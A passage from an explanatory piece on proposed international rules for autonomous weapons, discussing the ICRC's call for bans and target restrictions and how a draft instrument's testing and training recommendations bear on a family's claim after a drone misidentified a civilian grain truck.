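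The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It had already said in August that it wanted such rules to add a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and to restrict all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon, a point the ICRC makes with a similar example.

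These proposals would prevent many dangerous uses, but perhaps not this one. The drone was targeting vehicles, and an army truck is arguably military by nature. The grain truck was still a civilian vehicle, but the recogniser misidentified it. A rule about permitted targets helps only if the weapon can recognise them where an army uses it, so such a rule would need to be combined with rules on testing and on where commanders may send the weapon.

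Whether the new instrument is binding could still matter to the family. The December draft had no provision on compensation, so making it binding would not by itself entitle them to any. But it recommended that states test these weapons realistically, understand their effects in different circumstances, and train operators in their capabilities and limitations. If those recommendations became duties, the family could point out that nobody had taught the commander what her drone would do without a radio link, and they would no longer have to prove that the army should have doubted a score of 0.98. They would probably still need their own government to bring the claim.
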